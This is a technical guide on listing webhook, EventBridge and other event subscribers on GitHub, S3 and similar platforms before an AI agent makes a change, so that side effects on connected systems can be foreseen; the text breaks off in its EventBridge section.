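# Finding Out Who Is Listening: Listing Webhook and Event Subscribers Before an AI Agent Changes a Resource

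## How a change reaches systems the agent never touched

Many online platforms that hold code, files or business records send messages to other systems when something changes. A push to a code repository can start a test run on a company's own server, and a new order in a sales database can start the printing of a shipping label. An engineer sets up such a connection once, perhaps years ago, and it then runs unattended. AI agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling a platform's application programming interface (API). When an agent changes something on a platform, it also triggers any systems that other people have connected to it. Platforms usually offer API calls that list these systems, and the agent or the person supervising it can make those calls before the change. How useful the list is depends on how the messages travel and who is allowed to read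 the list.

### One deleted file

Suppose an agent is tidying a bucket, a named container for files in S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent deletes an old contract, and S3 produces a message recording the deletion. Two years earlier, an engineer set up the bucket so that every such message starts a small program. That program treats a missing contract as a cancelled one, so it closes the customer's record and emails the customer to confirm the cancellation.

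The agent learns only that its call succeeded. AWS's *DeleteObject* reference page lists the reply as HTTP status 204 with an empty body and at most a few headers about file versions and charges, so nothing in it concerns the program or the email. Checking again a moment later might not help either, because S3 typically takes seconds to deliver a notification and sometimes a minute or longer, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Event Notifications*. AWS designs for delivery "at least once", so on rare occasions one deletion produces two notifications, and a program that doesn't check for duplicates would send the customer two emails. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on business software that behaves the same way, with hidden workflows changing other records while the agent gets successful API responses.

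The message that S3 produced is an event. AWS says an event often indicates a change in a resource, which here means anything an agent might alter, such as a repository, a bucket or a customer record. A subscriber is any system registered to receive a resource's events. The small program is a direct subscriber because S3 itself sends it the event. The email service behind it is an onward recipient, which acts only because a direct subscriber passed something on. S3 keeps its subscriptions in the bucket's notification configuration, which lists the events to send to each destination.

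On GitHub, the code-hosting platform, systems usually subscribe to events through webhooks. A webhook's owner stores a URL and picks some event types, and GitHub sends an HTTP request with data about the event to that URL whenever one occurs. Whoever runs the server at that URL decides what happens next. The examples in GitHub's *About webhooks* include writing a log entry, posting to a Slack channel and deploying code to a production server, so a push can have very different effects through two webhooks that look alike in a list.

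Larger installations often put an event bus between a resource and the systems that receive its events. AWS's *Event buses in Amazon EventBridge* defines an event bus as a router that receives events and delivers them to zero or more destinations. Each rule on the bus has an event pattern, which selects events by their attributes, and one or more targets, which receive the matching events. In AWS's example, the pattern selects events from virtual machines whose state has changed to "running", and the target is a function in Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs on demand. An event can match several rules, each with up to five targets. If it matches none, the bus doesn't deliver it. So someone who knows that a bucket sends its events to a bus still has to read the rules to find out which systems receive them.

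The agent makes its calls with a credential, which is a token, key or role that determines what the agent may read and change. An account is one customer's separately administered area on a cloud platform. A tenant is the equivalent on a software-as-a-service (SaaS) platform, where a vendor runs one application for many customers. Events can cross account and tenant boundaries. For example, a central bus that collects events from other buses can be in a different AWS account, run by an administrator the bucket's owner has never dealt with.

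### Who holds the list

The agent does not know who is listening because the system is designed that way. Software engineers call the pattern publish/subscribe. *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (Eugster, Felber and colleagues, 2003) describes an event service that sits between the publishers of events and their subscribers. The service stores the subscriptions and does not forward them to publishers, who usually know neither who the subscribers are nor how many exist. Publishers do not wait while subscribers work, and the two sides need not be active at the same time, so a subscriber that is offline when the agent deletes the file may receive the event after the agent has finished its task. In an ordinary remote procedure call, by contrast, the caller holds a reference to whatever it calls, and both ends have to be running.

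Engineers want this separation because, as the software developer Martin Fowler points out in *Focusing on Events* (2006), it makes new components easy to add without modifying the old ones. Fowler also says it makes the collaboration between components very hard to understand. The entire flow is visible in code that makes requests but only implicit in code that emits events, which causes the most trouble when something unexpected happens. Several teams may have attached programs to a bucket that has been in use for some years, without needing to tell the people who edit the files.

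The platform has to store subscriptions somewhere to deliver events, so a list exists. The practical problem is finding the call that returns it and a credential that is allowed to make that call.

Even a full list of subscribers gives the agent only their addresses, such as a function name or a server URL, so it must find out separately what each subscriber does with an event. According to *"Data Incoming!" Event-Based Systems and Self-Determination* (2011), the sender of a request determines what should happen, whereas the receiver of an event determines its own response and may act or do nothing without any indication to the sender.

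### Systems that poll

A subscriber list includes only systems that someone registered. Many other systems follow a resource by polling, calling the API at intervals to check whether anything has changed. GitHub encourages its users to use webhooks instead, partly because polling many resources uses up their allowed API calls quickly, but polling works and requires only read access.

Argo CD is a deployment tool for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. It keeps running applications in line with files in a Git repository. According to Argo CD's *Webhook Configuration*, the tool polls its repositories every three minutes, and an optional webhook removes the delay. A production system may therefore be following a repository that has no webhooks. Argo CD can also prune, which means deleting from the running system whatever no longer appears in Git. Pruning is off by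 default in automated syncs as a safety mechanism, but a single command turns it on. If an operator has turned it on, an agent that finds no webhooks and removes a configuration file could take a service down within minutes.

Calls that list subscriptions don't return pollers, because the platform has no registration for them. The team that runs a poller knows about it, and the poller may appear in a log of who reads the repository.

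### Reacting to a change and being cut off by it

The contract program received an event and acted on it. Such an action can itself change a resource that has its own subscribers, and sometimes the chain of events leads back to the program that started it. AWS warns of functions that run on each upload to a bucket and then upload a file to the same bucket, so they keep triggering themselves.

A change can also do damage by cutting a system off. For example, S3 stores the notification configuration with the bucket, so deleting the bucket also deletes the subscriptions, and the programs that depended on them get no more input. These programs may well raise no alarm, because a program that never starts doesn't log an error.

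Renaming a repository is mostly harmless because GitHub redirects web traffic and Git operations from the old name to the new one. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* notes an exception for actions, which are reusable steps that automated workflows in other repositories can call by name. GitHub does not redirect those calls, so every workflow that uses an action hosted in the renamed repository fails with the error "repository not found". Even a complete list of webhooks would not have included those workflows, because they were never subscribers. The web and Git redirects also stop working if the owner later creates a new repository under the old name.

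The third case is the easiest for an agent to cause by following instructions. Suppose a user asks it to add one notification to a bucket. The AWS call for this, *PutBucketNotificationConfiguration*, replaces the existing configuration with the contents of the request. If the agent sends only the new entry, it removes all the others, and AWS returns the same 200 status and empty body as it would if the agent had kept them. The safe sequence is to read the current configuration, add the new entry and send back the full configuration.

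How to read a list of subscribers depends on whether the change will trigger them or cut them off. A subscription that covers only uploads will not fire when the agent deletes a file, but deleting the bucket removes the subscription itself.

### The right to edit and the right to list

Platforms generally treat subscriptions as settings of the resource, controlled by its administrator. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five levels of access. Users can push code and merge pull requests from the third level, Write, but managing webhooks requires the fifth, Admin. S3 also separates permission to change a resource from permission to see its subscriptions. An agent needs `s3:DeleteObject` to delete a file. According to AWS's *GetBucketNotificationConfiguration*, only the bucket's owner can read the notification configuration by default, but the owner can grant others a separate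 permission to read it.

There are decent reasons for restricting access to webhooks. Anyone who can add a webhook can have data about every push sent to a server they choose, which puts webhooks in the same class as access keys, and GitHub's permissions table lists the two on one line. Reading the list is less dangerous, but it can expose secrets. Docker Hub, a registry for packaged software, does not sign its notifications, so Argo CD has its users put a shared secret in the webhook URL, where anyone who can read the URL can see it. People who edit files also seldom need to know who subscribes to them, which was the purpose of the design.

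GitHub advises giving people no more access to a project than they need, and a careful supervisor will apply the same advice to an agent. However, a credential that only allows pushing code can trigger every webhook on the repository but cannot list any of them. Restricting an agent's permissions therefore limits the harm it can do directly, but may also keep it from seeing which other systems its changes could harm.

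On GitHub, the gap between what an agent can change and which webhooks it can see is widest for everyday edits. Renaming or deleting a repository requires administrator rights, which normally also let the agent see the webhooks. S3 can be worse because it has separate permissions for reading and writing a bucket's notification configuration, so the bucket's owner can let an agent overwrite a list it cannot read.

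Administrators can give an agent permission to see the list of subscribers. On S3, the read permission does this without letting the agent change subscriptions. GitHub's *Permissions of custom organization roles* lists a "Manage webhooks" permission that an organization can add to a custom role, but as its name suggests, it also covers managing the webhooks, which is more access than an agent needs to view the list.

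### A procedure in five steps

An agent may be allowed to edit a resource but not to list all its subscribers, so it cannot assume that the list it gets is complete. It has to work out what it is looking for and record where it could not look.

1. **Name the events the change will emit.** The same call can produce different events depending on the state of the resource. In a bucket that keeps no old versions, deleting a file emits `s3:ObjectRemoved:Delete`. If versioning is on, an ordinary delete only places a marker over the file, and the event is `s3:ObjectRemoved:DeleteMarkerCreated`. An agent that instead sets a lifecycle rule, so that S3 deletes old files by itself, will cause events of yet another type and may reach other subscribers.

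2. **List the subscriptions at every level where someone can register them.** A push to one repository can reach webhooks on that repository, on the organization that owns it and on the enterprise above that, as well as those of any GitHub App with access, as GitHub's *Types of webhooks* makes clear. A single call to the repository's own list covers the first level only.

3. **Match the events to the subscriptions.** Event types are one part of this and filters are another, since an S3 entry can restrict itself to file names that begin with `images/` and end in `.jpg`. If the bucket sends its events to EventBridge, the bucket's configuration does no selecting at all: AWS's *Using EventBridge* specifies that every supported event goes through, and the selection happens in the rules on the bus. When the change would delete or replace the configuration itself, every subscription in it counts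 as a match.

4. **Record what the credential could not see.** A refused call belongs in this record, as does a level that the agent had no means of querying, an account it cannot enter, or the unknown code behind a URL. So does the possibility of pollers. Without the record, a supervisor cannot distinguish "no subscribers" from "no permission to look".

5. **Decide.** The agent can go ahead, ask an administrator to make the calls that its own credential could not, or leave the resource alone. For the deleted contract, one permitted call would have returned a Lambda function with a subscription to object removals. The entry would not have mentioned an email, but it would have given the supervisor a function to look up, and an owner to ask, while the file was still there.

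## Listing the subscribers of a code repository

A GitHub repository has several lists of subscribers, whereas the bucket that held the deleted contract had only one. The repository, its organization and its enterprise each have a list, and there is another for GitHub Apps, which are programs that someone installs on an account and connects to some or all of that account's repositories. Reading each list requires its own permission, and no single credential can read them all.

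The first step is still to work out which events the change will produce.

### Which events a change produces

GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* describes about 75 types of event. An agent's everyday changes produce only a handful of them.

| Change | Events | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| Push commits to a branch | `push` | No event if one push covers more than 5,000 branches |
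| Merge a pull request | `pull_request`, `push` | `delete` and a second `push` if GitHub then deletes the merged branch |
| Create a tag | `create`, `push` | Neither event if more than three tags arrive at once |
| Delete a branch or tag | `delete`, `push` | No `delete` event if more than three tags go at once |
| Rename a branch | GitHub names none; assume `create`, `delete`, `push` and `pull_request` | GitHub closes open pull requests made from the branch |
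| Rename a repository | `repository` | Enterprise webhooks can receive this event too |
| Edit an issue | `issues` | A comment produces `issue_comment` instead |

A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the main code. Merging one produces a `pull_request` event, because the pull request's status changes, and a `push` event, because its commits are added to the target branch. Some repositories also have GitHub delete the source branch after a merge (`delete_branch_on_merge` in GitHub's sample repository record). GitHub counts deleting a branch as a push, so in these repositories a deployment server that subscribes to `push` would get two requests from one merge. In repositories with a merge queue, which tests waiting pull requests as a group, GitHub also sends a `merge_group` event when a pull request joins the queue. Only GitHub Apps can receive this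 event.

The exceptions for bulk changes matter when a subscriber is supposed to react. Suppose a company's release build starts whenever someone pushes a new tag, a fixed label on one version of the code. The build starts if an agent pushes three tags together, but if it pushes four, GitHub creates no event and the build never runs. An agent that depends on a webhook to finish its job should therefore push at most three tags at a time. GitHub also doesn't deliver messages larger than 25 MB.

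The webhook events for a branch rename are harder to predict, because GitHub's *Renaming a branch* describes what happens to the branch but doesn't name the events. Since one branch name disappears and another appears, it is safest to assume that a rename triggers both deletion and creation events. GitHub also moves open pull requests that target the old name and closes those that come from the renamed branch, which may well trigger `pull_request` events. A supervisor who needs to be certain can rename a branch in a scratch repository with a test webhook attached and see which events arrive.

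Renaming a branch can also break systems that never subscribed to events. GitHub redirects ordinary web links to the new branch name, but it doesn't redirect `git pull` or links to raw files. A deployment tool that polls the old branch can no longer fetch the code, and workflows in other repositories that reference an action by the old branch name fail. Anyone with write access can rename most branches, but only an administrator can rename the default branch or a protected branch.

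Webhooks subscribe to types of event, not to particular actions within a type. A webhook for `issues` receives a message when someone assigns an issue and when someone edits its text, and the receiving code filters out the messages it doesn't need. Event names can also be misleading, since the `label` event covers changes to the label itself, such as its creation, while adding a label to an issue is an action under `issues`.

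A push can also reach systems that do not subscribe to `push`. By default, GitHub creates a check suite, a set of test results for one commit, whenever someone pushes code. GitHub's *Using the REST API to interact with checks* explains that GitHub then sends a `check_suite` event to every GitHub App with permission to write checks. GitHub subscribes those apps automatically. An app usually gets one event per commit, even if the same commit is pushed to several branches, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check suites*.

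GitHub Actions, GitHub's own automation service, can also respond to events in a repository. It runs workflows from files in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder, and many of them start on a push. Workflows aren't webhooks, so they don't appear in any list of webhooks, but an agent that can read the code can read these files. Each run also produces `workflow_run` and `workflow_job` events, which may have other subscribers.

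### Webhooks on the repository

The call `GET /repos/{owner}/{repo}/hooks` returns the webhooks registered on one repository. A person needs administrator access to manage these webhooks. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks* lists a read-level "Webhooks" permission for fine-grained tokens, whose owners choose each permission separately. An administrator can therefore give an agent a token that can list the webhooks but not add, edit or delete them. A request made without this permission may return a 404 error, the code for a resource that doesn't exist.

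Four fields in each entry matter most for predicting the effects of a change:

- `events` holds the event types. It can also hold a single asterisk, which means every event available at that level, so an agent that searches the field only for the word `push` would miss a webhook that receives every push.
- `active` is true if GitHub sends messages to the webhook. If it is false, the subscription exists but is switched off, and an administrator can switch it back on at any time.
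- `config.url` is the address that receives the messages. Each entry also has a top-level `url`, which is only the address of the webhook's own record in GitHub's API.
- `last_response` describes the receiving server's most recent reply. GitHub may return null here if it has made no delivery for 30 days. That doesn't prove that the webhook is dead, since a webhook for yearly releases is silent for most of the year.

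The entry doesn't include the webhook's creator or purpose, and its `name` field is always `web`. Webhooks also can't be filtered by branch, so a webhook for `push` receives pushes to every branch, including an experimental branch that an agent creates for its own use.

The number of entries can differ from the number of systems, because GitHub lets several webhooks share one address as long as their events don't overlap. An agent that reads only the first page of the list might also miss some webhooks. GitHub returns 30 entries per page by default and up to 100 on request, and a repository can have more than 30 webhooks because the limit of 20 applies to each event type separately.

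An agent looking for subscribers may also find the wrong list. The repository record in GitHub's API has `subscribers_count` and `subscribers_url` fields, but these concern people who chose to watch the repository and receive notifications about it. The `hooks_url` field leads to the webhooks.

Each entry contains a `ping_url` and a `test_url`. A POST call to the `ping_url` makes GitHub send the subscriber a real `ping` event, and one to the `test_url` makes it resend the latest push if the webhook subscribes to pushes. If the subscriber is a server that deploys whatever it receives, the test may start a deployment to production. Both calls need only the read level of the "Webhooks" permission, so giving an agent a read-only token does not rule out these deliveries. A supervisor should therefore tell the agent not to call either address while it is investigating.

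An agent can also cut off a subscriber by accident when it edits a webhook. If the agent sends a new `events` array in an update, GitHub replaces the whole set of event types, much as S3 replaces a notification configuration. Repository webhooks also accept `add_events`, which keeps the existing types. GitHub signs messages with a shared secret so that the receiver can verify where they came from, and an update to the webhook's configuration that leaves out the secret removes it. The agent can't copy the old secret into its request because GitHub returns only asterisks in its place. GitHub's separate call for changing individual configuration settings is the better choice when only the address needs to change.

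### Webhooks on the organization

An organization webhook can receive events from all the repositories the organization owns, as well as events outside any repository, such as a new member joining. `GET /orgs/{org}/hooks` lists these webhooks. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks*, the caller must be an organization owner or hold the "Manage organization webhooks" permission. A fine-grained token needs read access to the organization's webhooks, which is separate from the repository permission of the same name. An older "classic" token needs the `admin:org_hook` scope.

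The response has the same `events`, `active` and `config.url` fields as the repository list. GitHub's sample entry has no `last_response` or test address, but it has a ping address that sends a real message when called. The entry also doesn't name any repositories, so the agent should assume that a webhook for `push` receives pushes from every repository.

A repository administrator who isn't an organization owner can have full control of a repository and still not know about an organization webhook that receives every push. Repositories in personal accounts don't have this problem because GitHub doesn't allow webhooks on personal accounts. Their subscribers are either on the repository itself or connected through GitHub Apps.

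Even an organization owner doesn't necessarily get the full list. The reason is a rule about OAuth apps, which are outside programs that act on GitHub with access a user has granted them. GitHub states two restrictions:

- An OAuth app cannot list webhooks that it did not create.
- A user cannot list webhooks that an OAuth app created.

Suppose an organization has five webhooks for `push`. Its owner created three of them, and a deployment service connected as an OAuth app created the other two. The owner's token returns only the first three, and the deployment service's token returns only the other two. An AI agent that connects through a different OAuth app, which has created no webhooks, gets none of the five. To get the full list, someone would have to combine the owner's results with those from every OAuth app that might have created a webhook. GitHub states this rule for organization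 webhooks but not on its reference page for repository webhooks.

Connecting an agent through OAuth with a more senior user account therefore does not help. Even if an organization owner approves the connection, the agent still cannot list the owner's webhooks. The owner should list them with a personal token and pass the result to the agent.

### Webhooks on the enterprise

Enterprise owners can create global webhooks that cover all the organizations and repositories in the enterprise. GitHub lists both the web interface and the API as ways to manage repository and organization webhooks, but only the web interface for global ones. An agent that works through the API would need an enterprise owner to copy the list of global webhooks from the settings page.

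Global webhooks don't receive every type of event. In GitHub's event reference, `push`, `pull_request` and `issues` are available to repository webhooks, organization webhooks and GitHub Apps, but not to enterprise webhooks. The `repository` event is available to enterprises, so a global webhook can react when an agent renames a repository. A push can trigger a global webhook indirectly, because a push often starts a workflow and global webhooks can receive `workflow_run` and `workflow_job` events.

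GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, does have an API call for the list. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for global webhooks* gives it as `GET /admin/hooks`. Only site administrators can use it, and they need a classic token. Ordinary users get a 404 error. Global webhooks on that edition receive only `organization`, `user`, `repository`, `team`, `member`, `membership`, `fork` and `ping` events, so they do not receive pushes either.

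GitHub allows 20 webhooks per event type at each of the three levels. A single push could therefore trigger up to 40 webhooks, 20 on the repository and 20 on the organization, and renaming the repository could trigger up to 60. Any subscribed GitHub Apps would add to these totals.

### GitHub Apps

Many commercial services for testing, scanning and deploying code connect to GitHub as apps. Each app has a single webhook, which GitHub creates with no event types selected, and the app's developer then chooses the types. That webhook receives events from every organization that installs the app. Installing the app doesn't create a webhook in the organization, so the app doesn't appear in either of the two lists of webhooks that the organization can read.

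An organization owner can list all the apps installed on the organization's repositories with `GET /orgs/{org}/installations`. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organizations* specifies that a fine-grained token needs read access to the organization's "Administration" settings. The `events` field lists the event types each app subscribes to, and `suspended_at` contains a date if someone has suspended the installation.

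The `permissions` field is as important as `events`. An app with write access to checks receives `check_suite` events after a push even if `push` isn't among its event types. Permissions can also rule an app out. The app in GitHub's sample response can access deployments, pull requests and commit statuses, but not repository contents or checks. GitHub requires at least read access to contents before an app can subscribe to `push`, so this app would receive neither `push` nor `check_suite` events after a push.

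The `repository_selection` field is either `all` or `selected`. With `all`, the app has access to every repository the organization owns, including the one the agent is about to change. With `selected`, it has access to some of them, and the response doesn't list which. The response includes a `repositories_url` link, but the link is the same for every installation because the call behind it returns the repositories of whichever app makes it. Another call, `GET /user/installations`, doesn't reveal other companies' apps, because GitHub limits it to installations of "your GitHub App", meaning the app through which the caller is connected. To see which repositories are selected, the owner can follow the `html_url` link in the response to the installation's settings page.

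Enterprises have a better option, because GitHub provides calls that list all the apps installed on an organization and the repositories each app can access. Only an app installed on the enterprise itself can make these calls, and it needs the "Enterprise organization installations" permission, which has a read level. A company whose agents work in many repositories could build a small internal app to make the calls and let the agents query it. The calls are available on both GitHub Enterprise Cloud and Enterprise Server.

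None of these lists includes the address that receives an app's messages. The call that returns it, `GET /app/hook/config`, accepts only a JSON Web Token, a credential that the app's developer signs with the app's private key. It rejects user tokens, installation tokens and fine-grained personal tokens, as does the call that returns the app's record of deliveries. An organization owner can therefore see that an app is subscribed to pushes but not where the data goes. The installations list also doesn't show whether the developer has deactivated the app's webhook, which would stop all deliveries.

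### An invented example

Suppose an agent at a retailer has to merge a pull request into a repository called `price-list`. GitHub deletes merged branches in this repository, so the merge will produce a `pull_request` event, two `push` events and a `delete` event. Nobody has pushed to the repository for six weeks.

The agent's token only allows it to write code and merge pull requests. When the agent requests the repository's webhooks, it gets a 404 error.

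The agent asks the repository's administrator, who uses their own token to list the repository's webhooks and finds three. The organization's owner then makes the other two calls and finds two organization webhooks and six apps, none of them suspended.

| Subscriber | Who can list it | Subscription | Will the merge reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | Repository administrator | `push`, `pull_request` | Yes |
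| Deployment server | Repository administrator | `push` | Yes, twice |
| Support team's chat channel | Repository administrator | `issues` | No |
| Audit log | Organization owner | All events | Yes |
| Staff directory | Organization owner | `organization`, `team` | No |
| Four apps | Organization owner | `push`, all repositories | Yes, unless a developer has deactivated the app's webhook |
| Preview-site app | Organization owner | `push`, selected repositories | Perhaps |
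| Code-quality app | Organization owner | Write access to checks, no `push`, selected repositories | Perhaps |

The administrator's list contained two systems that the merge would reach. The owner's lists bring the total to seven, with two more possible. The deployment server is the one to investigate first because it can change the retailer's live prices. Its `last_response` is null, but so is the test server's, because the repository has had no activity for more than 30 days. An agent that took the null value to mean the webhook was abandoned would wrongly dismiss the deployment server.

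The administrator can ask the deployment team what their server does when it receives two pushes within a few seconds, one of which reports a deleted branch. The owner can resolve the uncertainty about the two apps by opening their settings pages. Neither should send a test message to check whether the deployment server still works, since the server may respond by deploying.

The owner still cannot see several things. An OAuth app may have created other organization webhooks, which the owner could not list with their own token. If the retailer belongs to an enterprise and the merge starts a workflow, a global webhook might receive the `workflow_run` event. The owner knows the names of the six apps but not which addresses receive their data or what the vendors do with it. The shop tills are on none of the lists because they poll, downloading the price file from the repository every ten minutes.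 Logs record some deliveries, but only after the merge.

### GitLab and Azure DevOps

GitLab divides the lists differently, into project hooks, group hooks and system hooks. A project is GitLab's equivalent of a repository, and a group hook covers all the projects in a group and its subgroups, much like a GitHub organization webhook. Each type has its own API call, so an agent that queries only the project misses the group's hooks. System hooks cover a whole GitLab installation, and only its administrators can list them. They can be triggered by pushes, unlike GitHub's global webhooks, so they matter more for everyday code changes.

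Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting and project-management service, calls its subscriptions service hooks and organizes them by project. A project can contain several repositories, so an agent has to find the project's subscriptions that apply to its repository. Each subscription connects a type of event with a consumer, which may be a plain web address or a named service such as Slack. A subscription can also have filters that limit it to, for example, one repository or branch, so an agent can rule out some subscribers by reading the filters. On GitHub, the agent would have to count those subscribers as possible, because a webhook for pushes receives pushes from every branch. Permissions and paid features change on both platforms, so a supervisor should check the vendor's current documentation before deciding which credential to give the agent.

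## Listing the subscribers of an S3 bucket and its EventBridge rules

An S3 bucket can have subscribers in two places. The bucket's notification configuration lists some of them, and one call returns the whole configuration. The others are targets of EventBridge rules. To find them, an agent has to read the rules, look up their targets and test which rules' patterns match the event it is about to cause. The calls below cover one AWS account in one region (a geographic area where AWS runs its services). Other accounts may have buses, rules and subscriptions that these calls don't return.

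### The events a change produces

S3 stores each file as an object, identified by a name called the key, and reports changes to each object separately. AWS's *Event notification types and destinations* specifies one event entry per notification message, so an agent that deletes 500 objects with a single call causes 500 events.

The notification configuration and EventBridge use different names for the same event.

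| Change | Event type in the notification configuration | Event type on EventBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Upload an object in one request | `s3:ObjectCreated:Put` | `Object Created` |
| Upload an object in several parts | `s3:ObjectCreated:CompleteMultipartUpload` | `Object Created` |
| Copy an object | `s3:ObjectCreated:Copy` | `Object Created` |
| Delete an object, versioning off | `s3:ObjectRemoved:Delete` | `Object Deleted` |
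| Delete an object, versioning on | `s3:ObjectRemoved:DeleteMarkerCreated` | `Object Deleted` |
| Permanently delete one version | `s3:ObjectRemoved:Delete` | `Object Deleted` |
| Lifecycle rule deletes an object, versioning off | `s3:LifecycleExpiration:Delete` | `Object Deleted` |
| Lifecycle rule deletes an object, versioning on | `s3:LifecycleExpiration:DeleteMarkerCreated` | `Object Deleted` |
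| Add or change an object's tags | `s3:ObjectTagging:Put` | `Object Tags Added` |

Many upload tools split large files into parts, so a subscription to `s3:ObjectCreated:Put` alone may miss events for large files. A subscription to `s3:ObjectCreated:*` covers both kinds of upload. AWS lists no event for replacing an object, so an upload under an existing key counts as a creation. An agent that moves a file by copying it and then deleting the original causes a creation event and a removal event, which may have different subscribers.

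AWS's *Amazon EventBridge mapping and troubleshooting* shows that four kinds of deletion have the same event name on EventBridge. A rule can tell them apart by checking two event fields. The `reason` field is `DeleteObject` or `Lifecycle Expiration`, and `deletion-type` distinguishes a permanent deletion from a new delete marker.

A subscription to `s3:ObjectRemoved:*` doesn't cover lifecycle deletions, but an EventBridge rule for `Object Deleted` does unless it filters on the deletion reason. Lifecycle deletions are also harder to trace. The sample message in AWS's *Configuring S3 Lifecycle event notifications* lists `s3.amazonaws.com` as the identity behind the deletion. A team that receives these messages can't tell from them which person or agent set the lifecycle rule, perhaps months earlier.

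### Reading the notification configuration

The call `GetBucketNotificationConfiguration` returns the bucket's subscriptions. The permission for it has a shorter name, `s3:GetBucketNotification`, which is easy to get wrong when writing an access policy. In the output of AWS's command-line tool, the configuration has up to four parts:

- `TopicConfigurations` holds topics in the Simple Notification Service (SNS), which sends a copy of each message to every subscription on the topic.
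- `QueueConfigurations` holds queues in the Simple Queue Service (SQS), which keep messages until a program collects them.
- `LambdaFunctionConfigurations` holds the Lambda functions that S3 starts directly.
- `EventBridgeConfiguration` is the switch that sends the bucket's events to EventBridge.

Each topic, queue or function entry contains the destination's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which usually includes a region and an account number. The entry also has a list of event types, an ID and sometimes a filter. AWS requires these destinations to be in the same region as the bucket, so an agent doesn't have to search other regions for the destinations themselves.

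Topics and queues pass messages on, so an agent that lists only their names hasn't found the systems that act on those messages. For a topic, the SNS call `ListSubscriptionsByTopic` returns each subscription's protocol and the address of the subscriber, such as a function, web server or email inbox. A queue's readers are harder to list because they poll the queue and don't need to register. Lambda's `ListEventSourceMappings` call returns the functions that AWS has connected to a given queue, but the agent has to ask the queue's owner about any other programs that read it.

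A filter's prefix (the beginning of the key) and suffix (the end) are literal text with no wildcards, so the prefix `images` matches both `images/cat.png` and `images-backup/cat.png`. AWS's *Configuring event notifications using object key name filtering* (2025) requires a plus sign for each space and percent-encoding for most other special characters. The agent should decode a filter before comparing it with a key, or it may wrongly conclude that the filter `old+contracts/` doesn't apply to the folder `old contracts/`.

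S3 also rejects configurations with overlapping filters, where two entries could match the same object for the same event type. AWS gives the suffixes `jpg` and `pg` as an example, because a key can end in both. An entry without a filter overlaps with every other entry for that event type. Two entries can share a prefix if their suffixes can't both match, or if they cover different event types. A single object is therefore simple to check, since at most one topic, queue or function entry can match any one event. A batch of objects may still match several entries, so an agent deleting a mixed folder should check every kind of key in it.

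When EventBridge delivery is on for a bucket, the output contains `"EventBridgeConfiguration": {}`, with empty braces because the setting has no options. When delivery is off, the key is missing. Code should test whether the key is present, because Python treats an empty dictionary as false and a plain `if` on the value would report delivery as off even when it is on.

An entry can also remain in the configuration after its destination is gone. AWS's *How do I resolve the error "Configuration is ambiguously defined"* warns that deleting a Lambda function's trigger doesn't delete the matching S3 notification. One commenter on that page found that entries whose destinations no longer existed blocked every attempt to add a new entry. An agent that finds such an entry should report it and leave it in place, since the owner may have removed the destination by mistake.

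### Finding the receivers on EventBridge

The bucket's EventBridge setting shows only that events go to a bus. According to AWS's *Tutorial* on logging S3 operations, events from AWS services always go to the account's default bus, so the search starts there and takes three calls.

1. **`ListRules`** returns the rules on a bus. If the agent gives no bus name, AWS uses the default bus. According to AWS's *ListRules*, a page holds at most 100 rules, and a token in the response means that there are more. Each rule has a name, a state and usually an event pattern, but the response doesn't include targets. A rule in the `DISABLED` state matches nothing until someone enables it. A rule that has only a schedule runs by the clock, so the agent can set it aside.

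2. **`ListTargetsByRule`** returns the targets of one rule, so the agent makes the call once per rule. The most important field is the target's ARN. Some entries also show what the target will do, because the fields in AWS's *ListTargetsByRule* include the SQL statement that a rule runs on a Redshift database and the number of container tasks it starts. If a target is another event bus, the agent has to repeat the search there and give that bus's name in each call.

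3. **`TestEventPattern`** takes one event pattern and one sample event, and returns true or false. The call only compares the two, so it is safe to use during an investigation, unlike the test addresses in GitHub's webhook records.

On a bus with hundreds of rules, an agent can avoid unnecessary calls by running the test first and looking up targets only for the rules that match.

The agent has to write the sample event itself. For a permanent deletion from a bucket called `claims-archive`, it could look like this:

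```json
{
  "id": "1",
  "source": "aws.s3",
  "detail-type": "Object Deleted",
  "account": "111122223333",
  "region": "eu-west-1",
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
  "resources": ["arn:aws:s3:::claims-archive"],
  "detail": {
    "bucket": {"name": "claims-archive"},
    "object": {"key": "letters/2019/0001.pdf"},
    "requester": "111122223333",
    "reason": "DeleteObject",
    "deletion-type": "Permanently Deleted"
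  }
}
```

AWS's *test-event-pattern* lists the seven fields above `detail` as mandatory, although its example leaves out `resources`. The fields inside `detail` matter just as much, because an event matches only if it satisfies every field in the pattern.

Testing a rule with an inaccurate sample event can give a wrong answer. AWS's *How do I create and troubleshoot an EventBridge rule* gives a pattern for the creation or deletion of `.zip` files of at least 15 MB in one bucket. However, AWS's *EventBridge event message structure* notes that a deletion event includes attributes such as size only when S3 creates a delete marker, so the pattern can't match a permanent deletion. If an agent took a sample upload event and changed only its type to `Object Deleted`, the event would still include the size, and the test would return true even though a permanent deletion would never trigger the rule.

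The opposite mistake is worse because it hides a real subscriber. If the sample lacks a field that the real event will contain, such as `requester`, a rule that checks the field fails the test but still runs on the real event. Matching is also case-sensitive, and EventBridge, unlike most AWS services, treats a colon and a slash in an ARN as different characters. The safest sample is a real event of the same kind from the same bucket, with only the key and the time changed.

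Searching the patterns for the bucket's name can miss rules that the test would catch. For example, the pattern `{"source": ["aws.s3"]}` names no bucket, so it matches events from every bucket that sends them to the bus. Patterns can also filter on the object key, so an agent about to delete several kinds of file should test a sample of each.

If events from the default bus reach one of EventBridge's newer, enhanced custom buses, the agent needs to list that bus's subscribers separately, because `ListRules` returns rules rather than subscribers. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Enhanced Custom Event Buses for EventBridge* (2026) reports that organizations can share these buses across accounts. They deliver events to subscribers that users create on the bus, while the older custom buses, which AWS now labels "Classic", use rules and targets. AWS's *What Is Amazon EventBridge?* recommends the newer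 kind for new applications.

### From a known target back to its rules

EventBridge also has a `ListRuleNamesByTarget` call, which takes the ARN of a target and returns the names of the rules that can invoke it. AWS's *ListRuleNamesByTarget* includes an example in which the target is a Lambda function and the call returns five rules, `test1` to `test5`.

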